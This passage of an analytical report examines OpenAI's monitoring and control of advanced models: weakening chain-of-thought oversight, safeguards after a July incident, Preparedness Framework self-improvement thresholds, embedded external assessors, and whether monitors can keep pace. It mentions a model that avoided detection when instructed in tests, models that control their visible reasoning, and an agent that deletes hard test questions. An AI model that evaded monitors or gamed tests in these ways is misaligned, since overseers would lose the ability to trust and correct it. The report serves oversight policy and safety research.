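The method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out. Pachocki gives two other reasons. Reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it.

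Mixing reasoning with messages complicates OpenAI's plan, because the automated researcher is supposed to be many agents that constantly exchange messages and use tools. OpenAI would be reading the chain of thought when it is least reliable. The evidence about Astra comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it is less alarming than it may sound. Even so, the company concluded that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

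Pachocki expects developers' confidence in their monitoring to increasingly limit progress in AI. Kahn takes this to mean that companies will slow down, either by choice or because governments force them to. A company could also carry on with less confidence than before, and competition makes that quite likely.

Restricted environments offer some protection even when nobody can tell what a model intends. Pachocki told Heaven in March that very powerful models should run cut off from anything they could damage or use to cause harm. But denying an agent access to training data, chips and the company's code also leaves it unable to do much AI research. OpenAI therefore has to decide how much access each kind of work needs, and the events of July forced it to do this quickly.

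### What OpenAI changed after July

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, and later restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new protections.

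OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new safeguards. OpenAI now isolates work that runs model-written code more strictly and separates the riskier work from the internet. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous and did not cover every training run with tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators.

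If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule is sensible because the work stops when people are unsure, without anyone having to prove that the model did something wrong. Monitoring is a substantial commitment for OpenAI, since it takes about a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers.

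On 18 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The company was willing to delay important work, but it took a serious incident to make it do so.

### What happens when only one model pauses

A second set of restrictions, which applied only to Astra, had a different effect. From 7 August, staff could use the model only in more secure research environments, because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's most serious category of hacking ability. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their chips within a week, while the number of chips used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss.

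These percentages imply that, of every 1,000 chips in use before the restrictions, about 255 were used for Astra-class models and 745 for others. A week later, about 104 were used for Astra-class models and 873 for others, for a total of 977. The restrictions had cut work on Astra-class models by more than half but reduced the total by only about 2%.

If OpenAI wanted the restriction to keep a potentially dangerous model out of insecure environments, it largely succeeded, and it made sense to use the spare chips on less capable models. But restricting one model doesn't give alignment research much time to catch up, because researchers can keep developing training methods with other models and apply them to the restricted one as soon as they're allowed to use it again.

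The broader measures in July had a much larger effect. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. A pause meant to slow a whole laboratory would therefore have to cover all its advanced models, limit its total computing power, or reserve the freed chips for safety work. OpenAI writes that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how best to use such chips. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the secure environments, but its figures don't separate that work from attempts to make models more capable. The figures also cover only one week at one company. In a longer pause, teams might run out of useful experiments for the other models or get better at finding them.

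### The thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's main rules on when to hold back a model are in its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but the company announced in August that it would revise the framework. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for AI self-improvement.

A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with strong security controls and may deploy it only after sufficiently reducing the risks. An agent that fits the company's definition of a research intern may well meet this threshold.

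The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. A model can reach it either by being a "superhuman" research scientist or by speeding up research so much that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

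The automated researcher due in 2028 is thus quite close to what OpenAI's own policy treats as a reason to stop. It might stay below the threshold if people kept doing important parts of the work, so the company has a practical reason to say clearly what "under human supervision" means.

OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, on 3 September, 27 days after bringing in the August restrictions. The release came with stronger protections against misuse and misbehaviour. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical under certain conditions, and the company itself decides whether it has met them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards, management makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

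*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the blog AI Lab Watch, considers the High threshold for self-improvement reasonable because it sees little danger in models below that level. The Critical threshold is harder to defend. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this threshold would take effect too late, that OpenAI alone measures whether a model has reached it, and that the framework never explains what would make a research scientist "superhuman".

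The objection about timing is strong. If each generation takes four weeks and OpenAI waits three months to be sure, it will have built three generations before the speed test is met. The test could also miss a laboratory that is already largely automated. If agents did 75% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only four times as fast, below the required five. The "superhuman" test could in principle give an earlier warning, but only if someone decided in advance how to apply it.

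Experts have also questioned how OpenAI uses its thresholds in other areas. In July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the company needed to say "much more" about how its Critical threshold for cybersecurity works. Self-improvement has even fewer outside checks. Before GPT-5.5's release, outside organisations tested its biological and hacking abilities, but according to the critique of the red line, none tested its capacity for self-improvement.

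### The outside assessors

In the past, outside evaluators mainly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause serious trouble inside a company long before the public can use it. This applies particularly to an automated researcher, which OpenAI could use for months without releasing. Some earlier arrangements also gave OpenAI considerable control over publication. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

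OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the people overseeing them or the controls on them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
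- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also plans another assessment of the company's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to measure alignment.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

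These assessors will see more than outsiders usually do, including unreleased models and their training records. METR can choose what to investigate within the run it is examining. But Altman promised evaluators in September that they would get access like that of employees, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to that.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. Employees often know which tests nobody ran and which results worried people,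 and the list makes assessors less likely to learn this by chance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Both assessors may explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which is an important safeguard because readers can at least learn that something is missing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding about how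 OpenAI makes decisions.

The most serious restriction here is that Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an automated researcher might be such a model. The public would then learn about the alignment of the models it can already use, while the full report on the others would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is at least taking no payment from OpenAI, apart from the computing power and equipment it needs.

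In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. As OpenAI describes their assignments, none of the four assessors will measure how far the company has automated its research or how close it is to the Critical threshold for self-improvement, although METR has done similar work at Anthropic. OpenAI also still decides whether to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

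### Whether oversight can grow with the systems

OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and thinks this will let monitoring, alignment and security keep up with the models' abilities. If monitoring continues to use a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, a laboratory with ten times as many agents will need ten times as much monitoring, but not ten times as many people. Better models should also make better monitors. Noticing that an agent deleted the hard questions from a test takes much less ability than building a better model, so a monitor may not have to be as capable as the system it watches.

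The opposing view is that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide whether to trust the monitors. Monitors much weaker than the researcher may not understand what it is doing, and equally capable ones may have the same faults, especially if OpenAI trained them in the same way. The chain of thought is also becoming less reliable as evidence, and people still have only 30 minutes to judge a serious alert, however difficult the research behind it has become. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release. These layers help when one of them fails, but much less if the same misunderstanding affects them all.

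Each view is more convincing for some of the five decisions than for others. Staff can restrict an agent's access or shut it down without understanding its research, so they should keep these powers even if the systems become far more capable. Choosing subgoals and judging results require that understanding, so people will probably lose much of their control over both as projects become longer and more technical. By 2028, OpenAI's staff might still set the aims and be able to stop the work, but depend on other AI systems to identify when they should stop it.

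OpenAI would also lose more by stopping the system. If an automated researcher made the company's research five times as fast, a two-week pause would lose as much progress as the company would make in ten weeks without the system. The people with the power to stop it would then have to justify a much larger loss than they did in July, possibly with evidence they couldn't fully check.
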